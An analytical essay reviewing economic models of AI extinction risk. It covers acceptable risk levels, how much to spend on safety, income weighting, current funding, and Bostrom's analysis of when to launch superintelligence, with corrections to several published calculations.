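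The third result comes entirely from pure time preference, though it seems reckless for such a cautious planner. At a rate (ρ) of 3% a year, everyone who lives more than 196 years from now together accounts for about 0.28% of the total. If ρ is 0.2%, the date moves to about 3,600 years from now. If everyone's welfare counted equally and there were no other risk of extinction, no date would be late enough.

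Whether patience raises or lowers the acceptable immediate risk depends on η. At η = 1, more patient people would accept more risk, because they give more weight to the wealth that AI would bring. The acceptable risk rises from 45% to 88% as ρ falls from 3% to 0.2%. At η = 1.5, the same change in ρ lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%, because ordinary growth will eventually bring patient people most of the available welfare, so rushing gains them little. *The Economics of p(doom)* presents the first result as general, but its own figures for η = 1.5 contradict that.

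The 0.28% figure is itself doubtful. Jones's utility function, with the same η, growth rates and ρ, gives about 16%. The gap comes from the value assigned to life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption is at the minimum needed to survive, and they don't check the result against what people pay to avoid death. Their figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean an American could survive on roughly 85 cents a year.

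| η | Value of a year of life in *The Economics of p(doom)*, in years of consumption | Acceptable immediate risk in *The Economics of p(doom)* | Acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At η = 1.5, a year of an average American's life would be worth $17 million, about 70 times the figure Jones uses, and at η = 2 almost $2 billion. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much. A more sensible minimum of $400 a year raises the acceptable risk at η = 1.5 from 0.28% to about 6%.

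Jones's version is also flawed, since at η = 2 it implies that many poor people's lives are worse than death. Growiec and Prettner avoid this by setting the consumption level at which life is no better than death so low, but they then overvalue life for everyone else. No version of this simple function seems to value the lives of both poor and richer people correctly. Even so, the tolerances of 6% to 16% are low enough to matter, because the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% or 10% would be close to the limit and many prominent estimates of p(doom) are well above it.

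### Paying to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner also ask what society should pay to make AI safe if it can't stop AI. They calculate the share of consumption that people could give up every year, forever, and be as well off with safe AI as with risky AI and no payment. They report this share only for η = 1, because at higher values the planner would either not build the AI or would give up nearly all consumption to remove the risk.

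With log utility the calculation is short. Giving up a share x of consumption every year lowers utility by −log(1 − x) every year. In the baseline with 30% growth, average discounted utility in the safe future is 20.8. A 10% chance of immediate extinction therefore costs 2.08 a year on average, and

x = 1 − e^(−2.08) = 87.5%

Unlike the tolerances, this number doesn't depend much on the value of life. It would be 80% with a v of 6. To avoid certain extinction after 100 years, people should give up 92%, which Growiec and Prettner estimate at $17.3 trillion a year for the United States.

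Neither figure shows how much people alive today should pay. Giving up 87.5% would leave the average American with $5,000 in the first year. With 30% growth, she would be back at $40,000 after about seven years and have about $2 million a year after twenty, while still paying the same share. Most of the money would come from people far richer than anyone today, and the cost could be divided so that the first generation pays less.

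The paper also claims that even someone with the AI scientist Yann LeCun's very low p(doom) should pay at least 10% of consumption. That figure assumes that AI has already taken over, with a 1% chance of immediate doom and a further 1% chance of doom after 50 years. LeCun's estimate is below 0.01% because he expects no takeover, and the paper's illustration of his view gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance. Someone with his beliefs should therefore pay well under 1% of consumption, though even that would be far more than the world has been spending on AI safety.

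### Is ordinary risk aversion the right guide?

Economists estimate η from decisions about insurance, saving and taxes, which involve only some of people's money. Growiec and Prettner warn that using the same number for extinction is "uncharted territory". A person's wish to smooth her spending over time may have little to do with how cautious she wants humanity to be about extinction.

They also doubt that people regard extinction as just a large number of individual deaths. Someone who risks her own life may leave children behind, and her family and country carry on, but extinction leaves no one. The paper cites evolutionary work suggesting that natural selection should have made us more averse to risks that strike everyone together than to equal risks that strike people separately. Jones, whose model ignores the difference, notes that many people would instinctively want lower limits on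 extinction risk than his.

A few political leaders and heads of AI companies may make this choice for everyone, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to gamble. They may also feel that competitors force them to take the risk. Their paper uses an η of 1 or less to roughly represent how such people might choose. On that reading, the 33% in Jones's first table is closer to a forecast of what bold leaders might do than to a recommendation.

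### Waiting for a safer AI

Jones leaves out the possibility that safety work could lower h. He says it may be best to wait until the risk can't be reduced any further, and to apply his calculation then. Houlden adds this wait to the model as a six-month pause, during which the economy grows at 2%. Afterwards, the AI delivers 30% growth with a yearly hazard of 0.95% or 0.9% instead of 1%.

The pause raises welfare only when η is low and either ρ is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in the hazard. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. The pause does worse at higher, more cautious values of η because people would then run this AI for less time. With η = 2 and ρ = 3%, they would run it for only about three years, so a slightly lower hazard saves them little. With η = 1, they would run it for about seventy years and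 benefit from each small cut in the hazard throughout.

Houlden then lets society choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.6%, and a thirteen-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only when safety improved quickly and either η or ρ was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code behind these results had mistakenly found local optima instead of the best choice overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses for some additional settings, so the claim that cautious people have no reason to wait is unreliable.

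The model also leaves out what people might learn while waiting. If they don't know whether h is 0.1% or 3%, a pause that lets them find out could be worth far more than one that lowers a known hazard by a tenth, because they can't undo extinction if they guess wrong. The fall in h during Houlden's pause is also an assumption. In reality, h would fall only if people did the safety research and someone paid for it.

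## Is safety spending worth it for the people who pay now?

If safety spending protects the people who pay for it enough to be worth the money to them, their descendants' future wealth hardly matters.

The value of a statistical life gives a rough ceiling on what that protection is worth. American agencies infer it mainly from the extra pay for risky jobs. If workers want $1,000 more a year to accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP per person. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and how much people should spend also depends on how much of the risk their money would remove.

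### Jones's spending model

In Jones's 2025 model, people choose how much of their income to spend on safety over about ten years. At the end of that time, AI may kill everyone. If it doesn't, they live out the rest of their lives. Let p(x) be the chance of extinction if each person spends x. They are spending the right amount when the last dollar does as much good on safety as it would have done if they had consumed it:

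u′(c) = −p′(x) · βV

On the left is the welfare from consuming one more dollar. On the right is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by V, the welfare of the rest of a person's life, and by a discount factor, β. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, some rearranging gives

s/(1 − s) = ε · p · L

ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones divides $10 million by $56,000, average American consumption in 2023, and gets about 180. (The earlier examples used $40,000.) He takes ε to be at least 0.01 and p to be 1%, so the right-hand side is at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. By this rough estimate, Americans should spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

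Jones has to assume how the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, half of the 1% risk remains however much is spent. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, leaving a risk of 0.75%. He sets η at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk.

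Counting future people raises the baseline figure to 29.5%. For this case, Jones adds only as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen ones. The risk varied between 0 and 2%, the share of it that spending could remove between 0 and 100%, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

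Optimal spending is zero in runs where the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it, because even the first dollar is better spent on consumption. Cutting either the risk or the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of its baseline value is enough to bring optimal spending to zero. When Jones allows the risk to be as high as 10%, optimal spending is zero in only 13% of runs, and the average rises to 20.7% of GDP.

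### A problem with the units

The 15.8% figure can't be right on the model's own assumptions. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 0.6 years of GDP to people alive now. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost them 1.58 years of GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk, which is worth less than half a year of GDP to them.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones seems to have measured spending against ten years' income but the value of life against one year's income. That makes the benefit of spending look ten times larger than it is. The table shows his calculation with both measured in the same units.

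| Case | Jones's result, share of GDP per year | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% risk (baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 1% risk, counting as many future people as are alive today | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | not reported | 15.8% |

In the corrected baseline, the first dollar spent buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so selfish people should spend nothing. Spending nothing would also be best for them in most of the 10 million runs. Spending starts to pay for itself when the risk reaches about 2.4%.

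Jones's broader conclusion may still be right. The median AI researcher's estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, and at those levels optimal spending in the corrected model is 8% to 16% of GDP a year. But those estimates also cover risk beyond the next ten years. If the risk over the next ten years is 1%, and safety spending is as ineffective as Jones assumes, the case for paying depends on caring about people who don't exist yet.

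The back-of-the-envelope estimate needs the same correction. Multiplying 0.01 by a 1% risk and by $10 million gives $1,000 per person for the whole decade, or about 0.18% of consumption a year. For the United States, that is about $34 billion a year. (This doesn't fall to zero, because fixing ε at 0.01 makes the first few dollars extremely effective.)

### Covid and asteroids

Jones also argues that AI may justify a sacrifice like the one Americans made during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they gave up nearly 4% of GDP and the mortality risk was around 0.3%.

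This comparison is weak evidence. The 0.3% reflects deaths that happened despite the precautions, but to calculate what Americans paid per life saved, we would need to know how many deaths the precautions prevented. Nobody chose the 4% as a budget, and Jones himself says there is little sense that it was the best amount. In a paper written early in the pandemic, he and two colleagues estimated that it was worth paying 28% of GDP to avoid Covid, but they based that figure on the value of a statistical life, so it isn't independent evidence.

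AI safety research also differs from pandemic measures in who benefits. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that a government which paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that pays for AI safety research protects everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing.

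Chevalier suggests asteroids as a better comparison. A large one could end civilisation, and whoever deflects it saves everyone. She estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion, on a generous count, and has halved the risk. Over ten years, that lowers the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by about 1.2 in 100,000, avoiding 4,080 expected deaths. The country paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses as the value of a life ten years from now.

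Her figure is rough because she calculated it as if a "city-killer" asteroid that hits the United States would kill the entire population. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the price to about $1.2 million, which is still low.

Governments may spend little on asteroid defence because voters find it hard to judge very small probabilities and each country can hope that another will pay. These explanations are simpler than supposing that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, though that is possible. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. The asteroid budget is therefore better evidence of what governments will spend on AI safety than of what that safety is worth to their citizens.

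### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's usual method to the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They use Ord's estimates to calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and judge that these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

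Since a global catastrophe in their sense kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. They use the lowest value of a statistical life that the Department of Transportation allows, $7 million, and discount at 7% a year for ten years:

181,500 × $7 million / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

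About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures are worth their $400 billion cost to them even if they care about nobody else. Shulman and Thornley expect a 0.5-point cut in risk, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also use the department's central value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio is over 20.

The result is less informative about AI than it seems, because more than nine-tenths of the itemised cost is for protection against pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk the AI spending alone would remove. On their most cautious assumptions, $10 billion would be worth paying if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000.

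Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't already do this because of a collective action problem. A citizen who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit, and politicians expect to gain few votes from it. This seems a better explanation than indifference to risk, since the same citizens pay for airbags and smoke alarms.

Some advocates of AI safety prefer to rely on longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters enormously, and argue that extinction would prevent a vast number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use that argument because it demands too much. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth extreme sacrifices now. A government that believed this might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies,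 or train people to live in sealed underground colonies and rebuild civilisation afterwards. It would pay for these things by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it.

They also claim that the spending justified by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much. The best measures come first, and later ones have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only 0.25.

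That is plausible, but Shulman and Thornley illustrate it without measuring it. A longtermist could also reply that the remaining risk matters most, because on her view even a small part of it outweighs everything the present generation would give up. Shulman and Thornley's political argument, that a democratic government can't keep a policy most voters reject, is stronger.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" also allows for spending on behalf of future people, as long as citizens are willing to pay for it. If each American were willing to give $5 a year to protect the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that would help survivors of a catastrophe rebuild.

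### The price of a life in poor countries

The $10 million figure is for Americans, and people with less money are willing to pay less for safety. Chevalier notes that GDP per person and estimates of the value of a statistical life are both about half as high in Europe as in America. The estimates are much lower in poor countries. Adding up these values without weighting them would count one American's death as much as the deaths of several people in poor countries.

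Income weighting reverses most of this. The table again uses the worker who consumes $10,000 a year, a quarter of what the average American consumes in the earlier examples. It assumes that both have the same number of years left to live, and it keeps the same form of utility function and the $10 million value for the American's life.

| η | Value of the worker's life in her own dollars | Weight on her dollar | Value after weighting |
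|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4.2 million | 2 | $8.3 million |
| 1 | $1.9 million | 4 | $7.7 million |
| 2 | $0.3 million | 16 | $5.0 million |

With η = 2, the unweighted value of the worker's life is 3% of the American's. Weighting raises it to half of the American's. The remaining gap comes from the assumption that a richer life contains more welfare per year. Anyone who thinks all lives should count equally can use $10 million for both.

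Evidence about the value of life also bears on η. In this function, when a person's consumption rises by 1%, the value she puts on a year of life rises by η + 1/v percent, where v is that value in years of consumption. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* compares this formula with published estimates of the rise, which range from 0.5% to 1%. If v is 6, η must then be between about 0.3 and 0.8. That is lower than almost all the estimates from insurance, saving and taxes, and much lower than the value of 2 that Jones uses in his spending model.

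If η were that low, future people's wealth would be a weaker reason not to help them. A dollar given to someone 55 times richer counts for 13 cents at η = 0.5, compared with 1.8 cents at η = 1. But the mismatch may only mean that this simple function poorly describes how people value their lives, as its absurd results for very poor people already suggested.

Weighting makes a large difference to the case for global spending. Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-point cut in risk would save at least 5 million lives worldwide on average, and fewer than 4% of them would be American. Suppose that everyone outside the United States consumes a quarter as much as Americans do, and that η is 1. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the benefits are:

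| Whose lives count | Benefit of a 0.1-point cut in risk |
|---|---|
| Americans only | $0.65 trillion |
| Everyone, unweighted | about $4 trillion |
| Everyone, weighted by income | about $14 trillion |

These figures assume that Americans pay. If poor countries paid, each dollar they spent would have to count four times on the cost side too. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme with the same effect on risk, which would be too expensive for the United States alone but well worth it for a group of countries that shared the cost.

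Someone who cares equally about all living people might object that there are cheaper ways to save them. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) makes this point against Jones, noting that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost $80,000 per life saved worldwide if they cut the risk by 0.1 points, or $16,000 if they cut it by 0.5. On those numbers, donors who don't count future people would do better to give to global health, at least until its cheap opportunities run out. But taxpayers who spend $2.2 million per American life saved are buying protection for themselves rather than giving to charity, and they pay less than a third of what their government considers that protection worth.

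### What people spend now

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on it in 2019. Philanthropists gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and may give $1.8 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which summarizes what the main donors have published about themselves.

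| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

The 2026 column is mostly guesswork. The Longview figure, for example, comes from doubling what Longview moved in the first half of the year. Some money also appears twice because one donor gave it through another. The research group FAR.AI announced more than $30 million of commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and its backers include two of the donors in the table.

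The totals leave out governments and AI companies. Some public grants are small. Four Canadian projects, for example, will each get up to $165,000 a year as part of a coalition led by Britain's AI Security Institute (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Companies have made larger promises, though a promise isn't evidence of what a company later spent. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years.

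Even $1.8 billion is only about 0.006% of American GDP. Jones told economists in August 2025 that it was "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion, and by January 2026 he was recommending at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. Both recommendations rest on the model with the mismatched units. But $1.8 billion is also far below the corrected back-of-the-envelope estimate of $34 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley, however, budgeted at most $1 billion a year for AI, which donors may already have exceeded.

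More than half of the safety funding expected in 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They are much richer than the average person would be even in a world 55 times richer than today's. So the complaint that poor people are paying for rich descendants doesn't apply to their donations, though it might apply to a general tax large enough to raise $310 billion.

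### How much risk does a dollar remove?

The least well-supported number in all these calculations is the effect of safety spending on risk. Researchers can study wages to estimate how much people value their lives, and they can at least ask experts how large the danger is, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk falls for each dollar spent.

Estimates of how much safety spending would lower the risk differ widely. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $400 billion of American spending would lower it by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by at least 0.1 points, about 22 times as much, although much of that reduction would be in the risk from pandemics. The table applies both rates to the $1.8 billion that donors may give in 2026.

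| | Fall in the risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 1 in 5 million |
| Enough to be worth $1.8 billion to Americans, at $10 million a life | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's minimum | 1 in 220,000 |

So current spending fails the test on Jones's assumptions if the initial risk is 1%, but passes if it is 5%. It passes easily on the other set of assumptions.

A third approach gives much larger effects. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, while its systems are overtaking the best human experts. The customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. If anything like that is possible, the customers would gain far more than they lose. But the probabilities are based on judgement,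 as is the assumption that the company starts with 5% of its computing power in safety research.

The first few billion dollars would probably do more than the next hundred billion. Even if the world had 10,000 safety researchers, $100 billion a year would come to $10 million for each of them. Some of that money could buy computing power, but training good researchers takes years.

Spending $100 billion a year might even leave the world worse off than spending nothing, according to another comment on the forum post, since people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of increasing it. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also make AI more capable. A donor can fund small projects first and expand those that work, but it is hard to tell which projects have lowered the chance of an event that has never happened.

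Money may also be the wrong measure of what people give up for safety. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He is too dismissive of research that might find other ways. But if he is right about what works today, people can't buy much safety with 1% of GDP, and would have to get it by waiting longer for whatever AI could do for them.

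## What does delaying AI cost people alive today?

If AI is delayed to make it safer, some people alive today may die of diseases that advanced AI could have cured. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should wait for a safer superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, whereas his earlier arguments relied mainly on the welfare of vast future populations. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses surgery will die of the disease anyway.

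### How a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives people alive today about 40 more years on average. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that risk would live for about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

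(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

The 1,400 years do nearly all the work. If AI added only twenty years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Discounting also greatly lowers the break-even risk, because most of the extra centuries of life come too late to count for much. With a yearly risk of death m and a discount rate ρ, a person's remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. If ρ is 3%, that is 18.2 years without AI (m = 2.5%) and 32.6 years with it, so the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%.

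People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by valuing x years of life in proportion to x^0.74, so a person would take the coin flip only if winning multiplied their remaining years by at least 2.6. Without discounting, this adjustment lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%.

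The exponent is 1 minus a curvature parameter of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from health economics. This parameter describes how quickly extra *years* lose value, whereas η describes how quickly extra *dollars* do, so someone could easily have a curvature of 0.26 and an η of 2. If the curvature for years were 1 or more, immediate death would be infinitely bad and no risk would be acceptable.

### How long to wait

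Waiting makes sense only if AI becomes safer in the meantime. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death before the launch (2.5%), m₁ her risk afterwards (0.07%), p the current chance that a launch kills everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces p. If all years of life count equally, people should keep waiting as long as

r·p + m₁ > m₀(1 − p)

On the left is the fall in extinction risk from another year of work, plus a small term for the year people live through while they wait. On the right is the chance that a person dies of ordinary causes that year, multiplied by the chance that she would have survived a launch. The two sides are equal when

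p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and people should launch once p falls to 18.6%. The table shows Bostrom's best delays at that rate of progress. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
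| Life is twice as good after the launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the best delay because it greatly reduces the value of the distant centuries of life that a launch might bring, while the years people could lose soon keep most of their value. But if life after the launch would be much better, a higher discount rate can shorten the best delay. For example, if life would be twice as good and the risk today is 50%, raising the rate from 3% to 5% shortens the best delay from 6.7 years to 5.7.

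Doubling the quality of life is a strong assumption. In the utility function from the earlier sections, with η = 2, even infinite wealth would raise an average American's welfare only from 6 to 7, or by 17%. The rest of the doubling would have to come from better health or new kinds of goods. If life improved by only 17%, the best delay in the third row at a 20% risk would be about a year instead of none.

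None of these delays would make AI safe in the everyday sense. Under the last row's assumptions, people who started with a 50% risk and waited 8.4 years would still launch an AI that had a 21% chance of killing everyone.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch than moderate progress does. If all years count equally and the risk today is 50%, people should wait 9.4 years when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. When it removes nine-tenths, they should wait only 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. When it removes a hundredth, they should not wait at all, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

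Bostrom also considers what happens if safety progress is uneven. He expects researchers to learn most between building a system capable of superintelligence and deploying it widely, because they can then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. Once it exists, researchers remove about 30% of the remaining risk in less than four months and a quarter of the rest over the next year, after which progress slows. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years. If people could also speed up development, he advises building the system at once and then pausing for the same 1.3 years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would then launch 3.7 years sooner than if they had neither hurried nor paused.

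The advice depends heavily on the late burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom assumes. It also requires people who have raced to build a system to stop just when it becomes most valuable. If they didn't, they would have given up five years of safety work and got no pause in return.

Testing makes the pause more useful. Bostrom considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. These tests can distinguish terrible systems from tolerable ones, but they are poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the same scenario, but with the size of the risk uncertain, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if whoever controls the launch is willing to delay after a failed test.

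### What a year's delay costs in lives

A simpler calculation just counts lives, without assuming 1,400-year lifespans or a discount rate. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. If AI would immediately end all these deaths, 62 million people would die because of a year's delay, while extinction would kill all 8.3 billion. By this count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

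Whether safety work can justify a year's delay depends on the initial risk. If the risk is 10%, the work has to remove about one-thirteenth of it in that year. If the risk is 1%, the work has to remove three-quarters of it. If the risk is below 0.75%, even eliminating it would not justify waiting a year.

The required cut is smaller if AI would do less for people's health:

| What AI would do | Cut in extinction risk needed for a year's delay |
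|---|---|
| End all deaths at once | 0.75 points |
| End half of them | 0.37 points |
| End a tenth of them | 0.07 points |
| End all deaths from disease and accident for now, but give each person saved only ten more years | 0.19 points |

The last row counts years instead of lives, and assumes that the average person would lose 40 years to extinction. Counting years matters because most people who die in a given year are old. They would lose as much by dying as anyone else if AI could make them young again, but much less than a child would if it could only cure their present illness.

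A slow rollout of cures doesn't reduce the deaths caused by delay in the same way. If cures took twenty years to reach everyone, a year's delay would push the whole rollout back by a year. About as many people would die because of the delay as if cures reached everyone at once, but the deaths would be spread over the twenty years. The number would fall only if people used the delay to prepare, for example by building clinics or speeding up drug trials.

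To give people 40 more years of life on average, Bostrom assumes that everyone faces a constant 2.5% risk of death each year. That would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the number he cites himself. Most people alive today actually face a low risk for decades and a high one in old age, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than his models imply.

Suppose the risk today is 20%, it falls by a tenth each year and all years count equally. Replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in the rule above lowers the risk at which people should launch from about 19% to 6%. The best delay grows from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less because today's population will die faster as it ages. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the best delay grows from zero to 2.4 years. The 97% figure doesn't change, because it depends only on the two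 averages, 40 and 1,400 years.

Even at the lower death rate, delaying AI to make it safer is expensive if AI would end ordinary deaths. An American who values her life at $10 million would pay $75,000, most of a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 0.75% risk of death. Anyone who believes AI would prevent these deaths should therefore be willing to spend a great deal on research that shortens the delay. It would be odd to oppose a pause because patients are dying but refuse to fund work that might make the pause unnecessary.

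### Who loses by waiting

How much delay is worth accepting varies widely between people. Someone who cares only about her own survival should accept a year's delay if it lowers the extinction risk by roughly as much as her own chance of dying that year. That is about 0.07 percentage points for a healthy twenty-year-old, 6 points for an eighty-year-old with a 6% chance of dying within the year, and 50 points for a patient with a 50% chance. Because most deaths are among the old, most people have a lower risk than the average of 0.75%. If everyone voted out of self-interest, a majority would outvote the old and sick in favor of a longer delay than the count of lives would justify.

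Poorer people also have more reason to gamble on AI, because extra consumption benefits them more. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year with a 2% yearly risk of extinction, and η is 2. Under the stopping rule from Jones's first model, the average American, who consumes $40,000 a year, should never switch it on. Someone who consumes $20,000 should want to run it for more than five years, until she consumes about $34,000, and accept a total extinction risk of 10%. But if η is 1, she should also refuse, because she would value a year of her life at 5.3 times her annual consumption, just above the rule's limit of 5.

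Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait for AI than people in rich countries, because their shorter lives outweigh the fact that their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is smaller when comparing the years that people of all ages have left, but it doesn't close.

He concludes that giving priority to the worse off would shorten the best delay. The sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, and the sick and the old may not live to benefit from a later, safer one. He doesn't calculate how much shorter the delay would be, and this depends on what makes someone badly off.

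The delay shrinks if people with few years left count as badly off, because the old then get priority. It grows if people who have lived for only a short time count as badly off, because the young then get priority. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old will both die at thirty unless they get a treatment, and there is only one dose. Bostrom thinks it would be strange to give it to the ten-year-old merely because the child has lived for less time. He finds it more plausible to judge how badly off people are by the total length of their lives.

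Another view is that a life is complete at about seventy and gains little from continuing. On this view, the best delay would be much longer, because old people would gain little from AI, while young people would risk losing a normal lifespan. Bostrom suspects that extra years look unappealing only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. These patients clearly valued their lives even in poor health.

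A weakness of the argument from priority is that Bostrom ranks people by how their lives would go without AI. If AI killed everyone, children would have had the worst lives, because they would have lived only a few years. A prioritarian who looks at how people's lives actually turn out would give their deaths more weight than the death of an eighty-year-old during a delay. Giving priority to the worst off could then justify a longer delay rather than a shorter one.

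### What life expectancy leaves out

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would end ageing for everyone, and gives no probability for it. His first calculation is very sensitive to this assumption. If there were only a 1% chance that AI would give people 1,400 more years, and they otherwise lived their normal 40, life expectancy after a safe launch would be 53.6 years and the break-even extinction risk would still be 25%. A critic in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. With a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk in this example falls to 0.8%, so the objection is much weaker against Bostrom's later models.

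Ordinary medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years would be no more dangerous to them than waiting less than ten years is now. But he treats this possibility as a variation on his main case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Narrower AI tools might help slow ageing, in which case people could get much of the medical benefit while developers delayed the most dangerous systems.

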